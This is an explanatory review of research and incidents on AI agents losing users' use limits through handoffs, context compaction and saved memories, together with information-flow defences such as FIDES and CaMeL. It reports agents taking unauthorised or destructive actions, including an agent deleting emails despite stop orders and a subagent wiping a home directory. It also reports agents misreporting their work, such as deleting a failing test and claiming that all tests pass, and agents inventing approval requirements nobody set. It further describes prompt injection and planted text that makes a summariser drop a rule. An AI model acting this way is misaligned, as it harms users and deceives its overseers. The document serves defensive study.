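In one compressed handoff, the writer left out that an approval could not be transferred, so a copy of the approved ticket also seemed to be approved. Under the plan in another case, redacting a document was enough to prepare it for sharing. The repeated compression was partly simulated, because a single model response produced every stage and the final note.

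### Why more damage led to fewer forbidden actions

Repeated compression weakened more requirements than deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions. For every ten weakened requirements, agents took about eight forbidden actions after deferral and about three after compression.

The two measures can differ because a note counts as weakened if it has lost something the next agent should know, while the executor's choice depends on the instructions that remain. A compressed note that reads "Vendor summary redacted, ask for approval" has lost the stop status and the name of the person who can approve, but an agent that follows it will still do the right thing. A note that reads "Send today, the approvals team can sort out the review afterwards" still mentions the approval but gives the agent a reason to go ahead.

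The results for the fallback support this explanation. Nearly half of the repeatedly compressed notes still contained the fallback. In the "restart state" condition, half of the requirements were weak by the researchers' measure, but every note kept the fallback, and only 1.4 percent of episodes ended in the forbidden action.

In a separate test, a light summary weakened a quarter of the requirements and led to no forbidden actions. But notes compressed over three or four simulated steps, with added pressure to deliver, weakened every requirement, and about 80 percent of them led to the forbidden action.

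The executor's instructions also made forbidden actions more likely. The researchers told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, to stop for an explicit blocker and to treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor that read "a formality" and went ahead was following its instructions. These instructions isolate the effect of the note, but a more cautious agent might have stopped at the caveat. The figures also don't measure how often agents weaken requirements in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the pressures on the writer.

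The models differed widely even under these instructions. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7 percent of requirements and never chose the forbidden action. DeepSeek's V4 Pro with extended reasoning weakened 64.8 percent and chose the forbidden action in 58.3 percent of episodes.

The measure of overall weakening seems sound. Five other models judged 240 handoffs with the condition hidden, and their majority verdict matched the automatic checker's about 93 percent of the time. Agreement was only 65 percent on whether a note still identified who could resolve the problem, so those figures are less reliable.

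### Repairing the note or instructing its reader

Sun and colleagues ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executors each. Without repair, the executors chose the forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs and recognised the requirement as a blocker in 6.2 percent. Restoring all four parts raised recognition to 99.2 percent and cut forbidden actions to zero.

Another test restored one part at a time, using newly written handoffs for the same tasks.

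| Part restored | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition | 73.4% |
| Who can resolve it | 21.9% |
| Safe fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Naming the unmet condition barely helped, which fits the vendor example. The stop status worked best, partly because the executors had instructions to obey explicit blockers. Besides adding the missing words, the repairs updated the note's status fields, and those that restored the fallback also replaced the recommended action, so some of the improvement may come from the new recommendation.

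The researchers also left the 64 handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and to zero when the executor was given stricter instructions or a permission record. But 95.3 percent of the handoffs still contained a weakened requirement.

### The agent after next

The damaged handoff does no harm if the executor declines to send the summary and the vendor's request ends there. But suppose the note stays in the project folder, and a week later another agent prepares an update for the same vendor. The executor's caution doesn't protect this second agent, which has no instruction to check authorisation and finds a note that describes the approval as a formality.

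Sun and colleagues followed a note only as far as the executor's decision, but Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, traced a decision through repeated rounds of work. In one case, a finance manager says in a meeting that he personally favours an 18 percent discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. A later summary leaves out that limitation, an agent records the request as reviewed in the customer database, and the final email tells the customer that the discount is approved.

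In the first round, agents across ten models misstated the decision in 2 percent of written summaries and 29 percent of database entries. In the second round, they misstated it in 40 percent of written summaries. This is consistent with later agents relying on bad records, but fewer runs produced a summary in the second round, so the two sets of summaries may not be fully comparable. The decision most often changed first in the database, so giving it a separate status field there did not protect it.

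Later agents caught many of the mistakes. Incorrect information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and in 60 of them it never reached the customer. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. An evaluation that checked only the emails would have missed most of the handoffs that contained incorrect information.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem constraint drift, which they define as a safety rule's loss of "operational force" while agents summarise, delegate and use tools. The rule may still appear in the original prompt or the final explanation but no longer govern the action that matters. In one of their examples, a user asks for a bug fix and forbids the agents to delete tests. An agent deletes a failing test during cleanup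 and reports that all tests pass. A check of the final answer alone would miss the violation.

To measure this gap, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private data. Filtering the final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 27.2 to 2.9 percent of runs, but agents still passed forbidden details to each other in 68.8 percent of runs. When the filter also covered internal messages and shared memory, exposure in those channels fell to 4.6 percent. Because the runs were recordings, the test can't show whether agents could still have done their work without the removed details.

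Li and colleagues accept that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" can't easily become a rule that a program checks. They would formalise only the rules that decide whether a critical action may proceed, and leave vaguer ones to written policy or human review. That approach would cover the vendor's missing approval, but many requests don't state so clearly what has to happen first.

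### A careful lead with less careful workers

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one agent drops a limit and another acts. In each of its 600 simulated office tasks, the user reserved some actions, such as paying a vendor, for later approval, but the agents still had tools that could carry them out.

The table compares three teams in which supervisors delegated work to other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship of its model family, and GPT-5.4 Nano is a cheaper model. The figures are averages over four team layouts.

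| Team | User's limit weakened or missing | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol leading Nano workers | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| All GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol often lost the limit when it restated the task, but all-Sol teams rarely overstepped. When Nano agents worked from Sol's handoffs, the same kind of loss led to unauthorised actions in a quarter of runs, so testing Sol alone would have made Sol look safe.

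In one run, a doctor asked for a cardiology note to sign before it went back to the referring physician. Sol's handoff, about 1,700 characters long, told the team to mark the note for signature but did not tell them to hold it until the doctor had signed it. The next supervisor forwarded an empty message, and three Nano workers each sent the note to the referring physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system. In another run, workers twice sent a child's immunisation record to a school before the required nurse review. The lead agent then reported that nothing had been sent.

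Stronger models do not necessarily pass on limits better, even if they pass on facts better. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents on bank compliance checks, where a fact such as a hidden owner had to reach the agent that made the decision. When a coordinator delegated the work, a model with 32 billion parameters lost 22 of the 26 relevant facts its agents had found, while the stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost one of 18. In *MasDrift*, Sol lost the user's limit far more often than the cheaper Nano. The tasks and measures differ, so this is only weak evidence that being good at summarising facts does not make a model good at passing on restrictions.

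Agents can break a limit even when it is passed on to them. The all-Nano team took unauthorised actions far more often than it lost the limit, so in most of those runs the limit must still have been in the handoffs. The gap was larger for Qwen3.7 Plus. In the deepest hierarchy, it lost the limit in 1.3 percent of runs and acted without authorisation in 33.5 percent. The model that judged these losses missed about one in six in a hand-checked sample, too few to explain the difference. The instructions may be part of the cause, because they told supervisors to use every relevant tool, or consciously rule it out, before finishing.

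Xu and colleagues also cite a real incident from July 2026, in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. The incident shows that subagents can exceed their task outside a simulation, but it does not show that a limit was lost in a handoff.

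*MasDrift* tested attaching permission rules to each handoff, and agents could tighten these rules but not loosen them. This almost eliminated unauthorised actions, but agents tightened the rules so much that the system blocked up to 54.5 percent of attempts at work the user had requested. Comparing each action with the user's original request worked better. Across all eight layouts, this cut the share of runs with unauthorised actions from 12.5 to 2.0 percent for the team of Sol and Nano, and lowered task completion by 4.5 percentage points.

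A check of this kind still depends on reading the original request correctly. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model with no attacker present. The model's decisions broke a requirement in 56 to 62 percent of runs when handoffs were unchecked, and in 14.6 percent when code checked each requirement the model had extracted. When the researchers supplied the correct list of requirements instead, the model's decisions broke none in any run.

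## Limits lost when an agent condenses its history or saves a memory

An AI agent can also lose a use limit without passing its work to another agent. On a long task it has to condense its history to keep going, and many agents save notes for later sessions. In February 2026 an agent began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, even though she had told it to wait for her approval.

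### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue described the incident in February 23 posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a short summary replaces the agent's working history. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

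Yue's screenshots show the agent running a command to trash every email older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued. She ran to the Mac mini and, according to Tom's Hardware, shut down the processes there.

The compaction explanation comes from Yue, whose posts do not include the summary that would confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) accordingly presents it as her report. Another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one.

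A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent three orders to stop while the deletions were under way. Either the agent did not process those messages in time or it processed them and kept deleting anyway, and the posts don't show which.

### How compaction works

The ordinary software around a language model, often called the harness, keeps a running record of a session. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies and everything the agent's tools return, so each email the agent opens makes it longer. The context window can hold only a certain number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Compaction then goes as follows:

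1. The record approaches the limit, for example 100,000 tokens in a window of 128,000.
2. The harness sends the record to a language model, often the same one, and asks for a summary.
3. The harness puts the summary in place of the record.
4. The agent continues from the summary. It can follow an earlier instruction only if the summary includes it.

Compaction is therefore a handoff from the agent to itself. In tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), records of 100,000 tokens shrank by an average factor of 182, to a few hundred words.

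The request for a summary is mostly about the task. Anthropic's standard wording covers anything that would help the agent continue, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but contains nothing about limits. OpenClaw uses a different template with a section for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user". If Yue's copy used that template, the summary left out her instruction even though there was a section for it.

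### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's task with a simulated inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. They asked an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete command, and only the instruction restricted its use. After compaction, a scripted message such as "Keep going" prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

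The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any session. Afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37 percent) and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 percent).

The researchers made 20 summaries and continued each one five times with different prompts, so the 75 sessions come from only 15 summaries and are not fully independent. They also had no group in which the agent carried on past 100,000 tokens with its full history, so they could not separate the effect of the missing instruction from the effect of a very long session.

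When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote itself something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while issuing the delete command and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How many limits survive

The same researchers built a larger test called ConPact. They wrote 15 instructions that a user might give once for a whole session, such as to draft emails but never send them, or to search the web before every answer. They inserted these, one at a time, at the start of long records of online chats, research sessions and agents working with tools. A language model judged whether each record's summary still contained the instruction. It agreed with a human reader on all 50 summaries that both checked.

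On average, 17 percent of the instructions survived across eight methods. Two of the methods don't ask a language model for a summary, and they kept almost none of the instructions; one of these just keeps the last five messages. The other six averaged about 23 percent, with wide variation. The table shows the share of instructions kept by two of the models, each with both templates, and by a repair described below. The records given to GPT-5.4-mini were about twice as long as those given to the others.

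| Method | Agents with tools | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's template | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's template | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's template | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's template | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate extractor | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

Losses are probably smaller in ordinary use than in the chat tests. Each chat record joined about 128 separate conversations, and even a human summariser might assume that an instruction from the first no longer applied by the last, although it began "For the rest of this session". But losses were also large in research sessions, most of which were single continuous tasks. The researchers also collected 126 instructions that programmers had written in real software issue reports, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of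 them.

Instructions about process, such as the one to search the web first, tended to survive least often. "Lead only" limits may therefore be especially likely to be lost, because they consist largely of a further check to make before acting.

Users can make an instruction somewhat more likely to survive compaction. With OpenClaw's template, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of instructions from the start of the agents' records and 80 percent from the end. Calling an instruction important helped. Repeating it also helped, though the benefit of repetition levelled off by about 30 repetitions. Shorter records helped more. At 10,000 tokens, the better methods kept around 90 percent of instructions in the agents' records, but compacting that early means compacting more often.

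A limit can also lose force in a long record that nobody has compacted. Using the agents' records, the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The model chose correctly 46 percent of the time when the record contained no instruction, and only 65 percent of the time when the instruction was at the start of the full record. It did so at least 95 percent of the time when the instruction came after a summary, immediately before the question. Much of the loss that one might blame on compaction came from the distance between the instruction and the decision.

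### Keeping a separate list of instructions

Asking the summariser more explicitly to preserve every lasting instruction raised retention on the chat records from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B, but most instructions were still lost.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by using a small model, instead of the summariser, to preserve lasting instructions. The model checks each user message as it arrives and adds a one-sentence version of any such instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to the end of every summary. The list kept between 90 and 95 percent of the instructions, and agents then chose the compliant answer 93 to 96 percent of the time.

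Part of the advantage comes from the small model's easier task. It considers one message at a time, while a summariser has to condense 100,000 tokens into a few hundred words. The list also puts the instructions last, where they have the most effect.

However, the extractor reads only what the user writes. If an agent opened a police report marked "investigative lead only", the extractor would not collect that limit. The procedure also has no step for removing instructions from the list. If Yue had told her agent to wait and later approved the deletions, the list would still have contained the order to wait, and the agent would have had to work out that it no longer applied.

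### A rule that agents obeyed until the summary dropped it

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break a rule once compaction has removed it. Each run started with a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models.

When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it in any run. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of runs. The rate was zero for GLM-5.1, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 percent of runs, so on average the rule kept about a third of its effect after compaction.

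Agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38 percent of the 315 runs where the summary left it out. Some of those runs included planted text meant to make the summariser omit the rule, but a smaller check on ordinary compaction gave nearly the same result, with no violations in 18 runs that kept the rule and violations in 40 percent of the 63 that lost it.

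Runs in which the rule survives may differ in other ways from runs in which it is lost, so Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. It never broke the rule when given the full history of about 5,900 tokens. This rules out the history's length as the cause in that experiment, but the histories in ConPact, where length did matter, were far longer.

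### Swapping the summariser

In most runs, one model both wrote the summary and acted on it. To separate the two roles, Chen had three models write summaries for one another, using only the five tasks with local workplace rules. The table shows how often the acting agent broke the rule in 15 runs for each combination of summary writer and acting agent.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
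|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed the most reliable model, but it broke the rule in about half its runs when it worked from another model's summary. Averaged across acting agents, GLM's summaries led to violations in 9 percent of runs and DeepSeek's in 60 percent. Averaged across summarisers, the violation rate ranged from 29 percent when Claude was the acting agent to 55 percent when DeepSeek was. The summariser therefore mattered more than the acting agent, but Chen goes too far in concluding that the agent did not drive the failure, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

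The software used with a model also affects whether it follows the rule. When Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a memory toolkit for agents, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs. A company that tests a model in one harness can't assume the result will hold in another.

### Local rules and general safety norms

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local workplace rules and by 6 points for general safety norms. Violations rose most for a rule that emails must be in English (67 points) and the ban on emailing outsiders (62 points). Violations of a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number did not increase.

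Models learn in training to refuse requests like the last one, so they don't depend on a reminder. They can't learn in training that one particular company wants its emails in English. Use limits are often specific to one setting in the same way. A model may have learned that medical details are generally private, but not that a particular scheduler is allowed to see an appointment and the other people at the meeting are not. A safety test made up of obviously harmful requests would therefore miss most of this problem.

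Where the rule is stored also matters. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness kept out of the summary. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from the user, 45 when it came from saved memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. A business that builds an agent can write to the system message, but a request typed by someone like Yue usually goes in the part that gets summarized.

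### Shorter summaries and repeated compaction

Shorter summaries drop the rule more often. As Chen cut the summary's length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. Long tasks also require several compactions, and after four, agents broke the rule in 78 percent of runs.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured this loss for 20 project decisions in a simulated 88-turn conversation. The decisions departed from common practice, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. After one compaction, 91 percent of the decisions remained, then 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three. The second and third compactions each removed a larger share of the remaining decisions than the first. The model kept working confidently and reverted to common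 practice without any sign that something was missing.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) suggest in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a review of how agents store and move information, that rewriting a record, rather than shortening it, causes limits to be lost. They cite a method that replaces old tool results with placeholders and leaves the rest of the record alone, which solved as many programming tasks as summaries did. But solving a task doesn't show that the agent kept to its limits. Chen compared four methods, and the worst, with violations in 38 percent of runs, kept only the most recent messages and rewrote nothing. The best had no violations and always kept the oldest message, which in that test contained the rule. Both of Chen's results fit a simpler explanation, that a limit survives if the method keeps the message that stated it.

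### Putting the rule back

In Chen's repair, the harness stores the rule outside the history and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and the inserted text averaged about 47 tokens.

An agent that refused everything would also have no violations, so Chen tested three models on similar requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The agents completed 99 percent of these requests when the rule was inserted and 90 percent when it was only in the original history. A clearly stated rule seems to help an agent recognise permitted requests as well as forbidden ones.

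The repair works only for a rule that someone can quote, as Yue's single-clause instruction could be. When an understanding builds up over several messages, or everyone in an office takes a limit for granted, there is no sentence to insert.

The result is also better than in the inbox experiment, where the agent still made deletions in 13 percent of sessions even with the instruction repeated. Chen's agents faced one request that plainly broke a rule, while the inbox agent had a long list of emails and repeated encouragement to keep going. The 13 percent rate may be closer to what a user would see on a long task.

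### Saved memories that lose their source

Many agents also save short notes, usually called memories, for use in later sessions. The note "The user lives in Seattle" might record something the user said, or something a third party claimed in an email. An agent may reasonably update the user's profile if the user said it, but should ask first if the claim came from the email. If the note doesn't include the source, an agent that reads it later can't tell which applies.

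In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse and present a test for it, AuthMem-Bench. They made 350 pairs from 50 customer service conversations with airlines, shops and phone companies. Both versions in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user states the claim, while in the other it comes from another source, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never endorses it. The later action is correct in the first version and forbidden in the second, so any difference in behaviour must come from what the memory records about the source.

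The researchers tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from widely used products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory gave an unendorsed claim more authority than its source allowed. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one set of instructions, saved none of the 350 unendorsed claims.

One error in 350 is enough to count towards the 48, so the rates are more informative. The table averages them over the seven sets of instructions.

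| Model | Saved the unendorsed claim | Saved it with too much authority | Share of saved claims with too much authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% |

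In the second column, GPT-5.5 looks about six times as safe as Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly because GPT-5.5 saved so few of these claims. When it did save one, it got the authority wrong nearly half the time.

When the researchers required the models to save the claim, 55.8 percent of unendorsed claims ended up with too much authority. Instructions to note who said something, how certain they were and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 9.9 percent.

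### Labels stored with the memory

Zhan and colleagues next gave agents ready-made memories. When the memory omitted the source, agents took the forbidden action in 50.3 percent of cases and the same action, when it was permitted, in 49.4 percent. Naming the source in the text of the memory lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5 percent. Adding a separate label that stated what the memory could authorise lowered it to 5.8 percent, while the rate of permitted actions rose slightly to 53.9 percent.

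The researchers also tested a general warning that memories might be distorted or unreliable. The rates of forbidden and permitted actions both fell to about 26 percent. Agents acted on fewer memories but were no better at distinguishing forbidden actions from permitted ones. The Wisconsin cautions similarly gave readers a reason to doubt every risk score equally.

In the last test, a model identified the message that supported each new memory, and a fixed rule labelled the memory according to who sent that message. A claim from the user could authorise an action, but a claim from the assistant or a tool could not. The labels reduced the number of cases in which the agent took the forbidden action from 59 of 350 (16.9 percent) to none. The agent completed 140 of the 350 permitted tasks with labels and 139 without them.

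This result is strong, but it comes from one system whose models the researchers chose for how well they had assigned or followed labels in earlier tests. GPT-5.4 mini, which they did not choose, took the forbidden action in a third of cases when it had perfectly accurate labels and no source in the text. The rule about senders is also crude because it classes a company's own booking system and a stranger's email as equally untrustworthy, though the researchers say a business could set its own categories.

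The model assigned each label while the original conversation was still available. Someone who later saw only "The user lives in Seattle" could not have worked out the right label, just as nobody could tell from "developed as the suspect" that the name Kimberlee Williams came from a face search.

### Limits that nobody set

Summaries can also contain restrictions and approvals that nobody gave, as a small share did in Chu's tests of small open models. Chu also cites OpenAI's reports on its own training runs. In one case, an agent followed task restrictions that its predecessor had invented in a compaction summary. OpenAI also flagged summaries containing instructions to hide failures or make up missing data, at rates of 2.15 percent for one model and 0.27 percent for another.

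Many of the invented restrictions in Chu's first set of tasks seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent had already connected the action with approval in its reasoning, with remarks such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". One summary then dropped the "might" and listed requesting approval as a next step, although the agent was free to publish. Agents often drop hedges when they summarise for other agents.

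Other restrictions came from misunderstood refusals. In one task, an agent was free to publish to a page called "release-notes". It instead asked for permission to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected the request because no such target existed. The summary then included a false rule that publishing the release notes needed explicit approval.

Removing the false sentence did not reliably solve the problem. On the first set of tasks, replacing it with neutral filler reduced the number of runs in which the next agent asked for unnecessary confirmation from 251 to 151 out of 256. On new tasks, in a test Chu had planned in advance, the number fell only from 126 to 119 out of 148, a drop that could be due to chance.

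The misunderstood refusals help explain the difference, because they were rare in the first set and common in the new tasks. In those cases, removing the false restriction reduced the runs with a confirmation request only from 197 to 190 out of 236, because the next agent still didn't know where it was allowed to publish. Replacing the restriction with the true permission, including the correct target, reduced them to 48.

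## How a system could carry a use limit and enforce it

Agents obeyed a rule far more reliably when the software around them stored it separately and restored it after every summary. A records system could do the same across a whole decision chain. In the invented case of R. Cole, police arrested him after a detective wrote up a candidate match as a "hit". The system could attach the use limit to the match as data, copy it to every document based on the match, and refuse to draft a warrant application that relies on the match.

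### A record for Cole's match

When the fusion center runs the search, its software creates this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Software ranked a photograph of R. Cole first among 200 candidates |
| Source | Search 4471 of a shop-camera still, face partly in shadow |
| Permitted uses | Looking for further evidence; telling a court how police got the name; passing the match to another agency |
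| Forbidden uses | Holding a photo lineup; counting as grounds for an arrest or warrant |
| Evidence needed to lift the limit | Something that ties Cole to the crime and does not depend on what he looks like |
| Who may lift it | A supervisor who is not working on the case |

The uses come from a fixed list so that a program can check them. The system forbids any use that appears in neither row.

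The record permits police to tell a court about the match but not to rely on it. Simply banning the match from warrant applications would have the same flaw as Europol's H1 handling code, because an officer could comply by not telling the court about the match. In this design, police must include the match in the section of the application on how they got the name and leave it out of the section on the grounds for the warrant.

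The search software should fill in the source field itself. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line of text defeated a simple check on where information came from. The fix was to tie each result to the request that produced it and ignore any claims in the text about its origin.

### From the search to the warrant application

The record then passes through the chain as follows:

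1. The center sends the detective the whole record. The limit has its own field, so nobody's choice of words can soften it.
2. A language model summarises the week's work on the case. The software lets the model read the match but attaches the restrictions to the finished summary itself, so the model has no opportunity to drop them.
3. The summary goes into the case file. The colleague who takes over sees Cole's name with the forbidden uses next to it.
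4. The colleague asks a program to draft a warrant application. Before it writes anything, ordinary code looks up every item it would cite as grounds. The summary doesn't permit that use, so the code stops the draft and displays the evidence needed to lift the limit.
5. A laboratory finds Cole's fingerprint inside the shop's till. The supervisor records the fingerprint report, her reason for considering it independent of the match, her name and the date. The code now lets this application through.

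The fourth step needs code because often nothing enforces a written rule. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 84 to 96 percent of the security rules in the instruction files that agents load when they start work had no matching control in the software.

The code must also run its check before the program acts, and the check must account for what the action will read. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single step. A check based on what the agent has already read would approve the email, because the agent hasn't opened the ledger yet. Their system instead works out which restrictions would apply after the step. A program that opens Cole's file and drafts the application in a single step needs the same kind of check.

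The fifth step also follows *APPA*, which lets a blocked action go ahead if an approved authority makes a recorded ruling on that exact action. The ruling leaves the restriction in place. If police later want to arrest Cole for a second theft, they need another ruling, because the match is still only a lead.

### The inheritance rule

The summary in the third step is a derived item, meaning something that a person or program produces from other items. Let P(*x*) be the set of uses that item *x* permits. If item *d* comes from sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

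P(*d*) ⊆ P(*s*₁) ∩ P(*s*₂) ∩ … ∩ P(*s*ₙ)

People and programs may use a derived item only in ways that all its sources permit. Whoever creates the item may add restrictions but not remove any.

Suppose an informant also tells police that Cole has been selling stolen goods. The informant's handler lets colleagues rely on the tip but does not want it to leave the department. A summary that draws on both the match and the tip has these permissions:

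| Use | Match | Tip | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for further evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a court how police got the name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass to another agency | Yes | No | No |
| Hold a photo lineup | No | Yes | No |
| Count as grounds for a warrant | No | Yes | No |

The summary has fewer permitted uses than either source. The tip keeps its own permissions, so the colleague can still cite the tip as grounds directly from the handler's report.

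The permitted uses don't depend on the number of handoffs. If someone summarises the summary ten more times without using new sources, they are still the first two. A label that each person must remember to copy becomes less likely to survive with every handoff, but an inherited restriction survives as long as the item stays in the system and the software records what each item came from. The second condition is demanding. In an experiment on shared memory that Shah and Kathrotia cite, stopping the measured leaks required recording 75 to 90 percent of the links between items and their sources.

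The rule suits limits on audience better than limits on evidential weight. If neither of two documents may go to a journalist, a text based on both shouldn't go to one either. But two pieces of evidence can together justify an arrest that neither would justify alone, and the rule can't account for this. Adding the fingerprint report to the summary can only narrow the summary's permissions or leave them unchanged. Kravchenko and colleagues prove the equivalent for their system, where further reading can never clear such a block. The supervisor therefore has to lift the limit separately.

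### Sticky policies and information-flow control

Researchers proposed attaching limits to data long before AI agents existed. In 2002, Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner proposed that people's privacy preferences should travel with their personal data, an approach that became known as a sticky policy. They did not suggest a strong way to keep the policy attached to the data. *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011) describes one that uses encryption.

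In their scheme, a hospital that sends a patient's record to researchers encrypts it and attaches a policy, such as a requirement to delete the record after three years. To read the record, the researchers must request the key from a separate organisation, the trust authority. The authority checks the request against the policy, logs what the researchers promise and releases the key. If the researchers pass the record on, they can add conditions to the existing ones. If Cole's match were shared this way, the fusion center would have a log of every agency that had opened the match and agreed to treat it as a lead.

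The inheritance rule and the check before each action come from information-flow control, an established computer security technique that labels data and tracks the labels as programs process it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to AI agents in a system called FIDES. The paper mainly addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent carries them out. FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

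FIDES can also keep restricted text away from the agent. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it and gives the agent only a name, such as "email 3". The agent can pass "email 3" to another tool without reading it, so the agent's later work doesn't inherit the restriction. Cole's system could do the same when a program only needs to file the match.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, also checks each action in code. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it leaves the language model unchanged and adds a layer that allows or refuses each tool call based on where the data came from.

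These ideas have started to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, though it does not yet cover every tool. The labels travel in a metadata field of the protocol that connects agents to tools. Software that doesn't recognise the field can still use the tool, which makes adoption easier, but it won't enforce the label.

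### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how enforcement affects task completion on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
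| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average across the four settings, adding checks to an ordinary agent cut the share of tasks it completed from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES recovered only 8 percentage points of that loss. The checks stopped every attack, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without them.

The policy was supposed to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker would want. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the names of stored items. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points on average. Both models are old, so current ones may lose fewer tasks.

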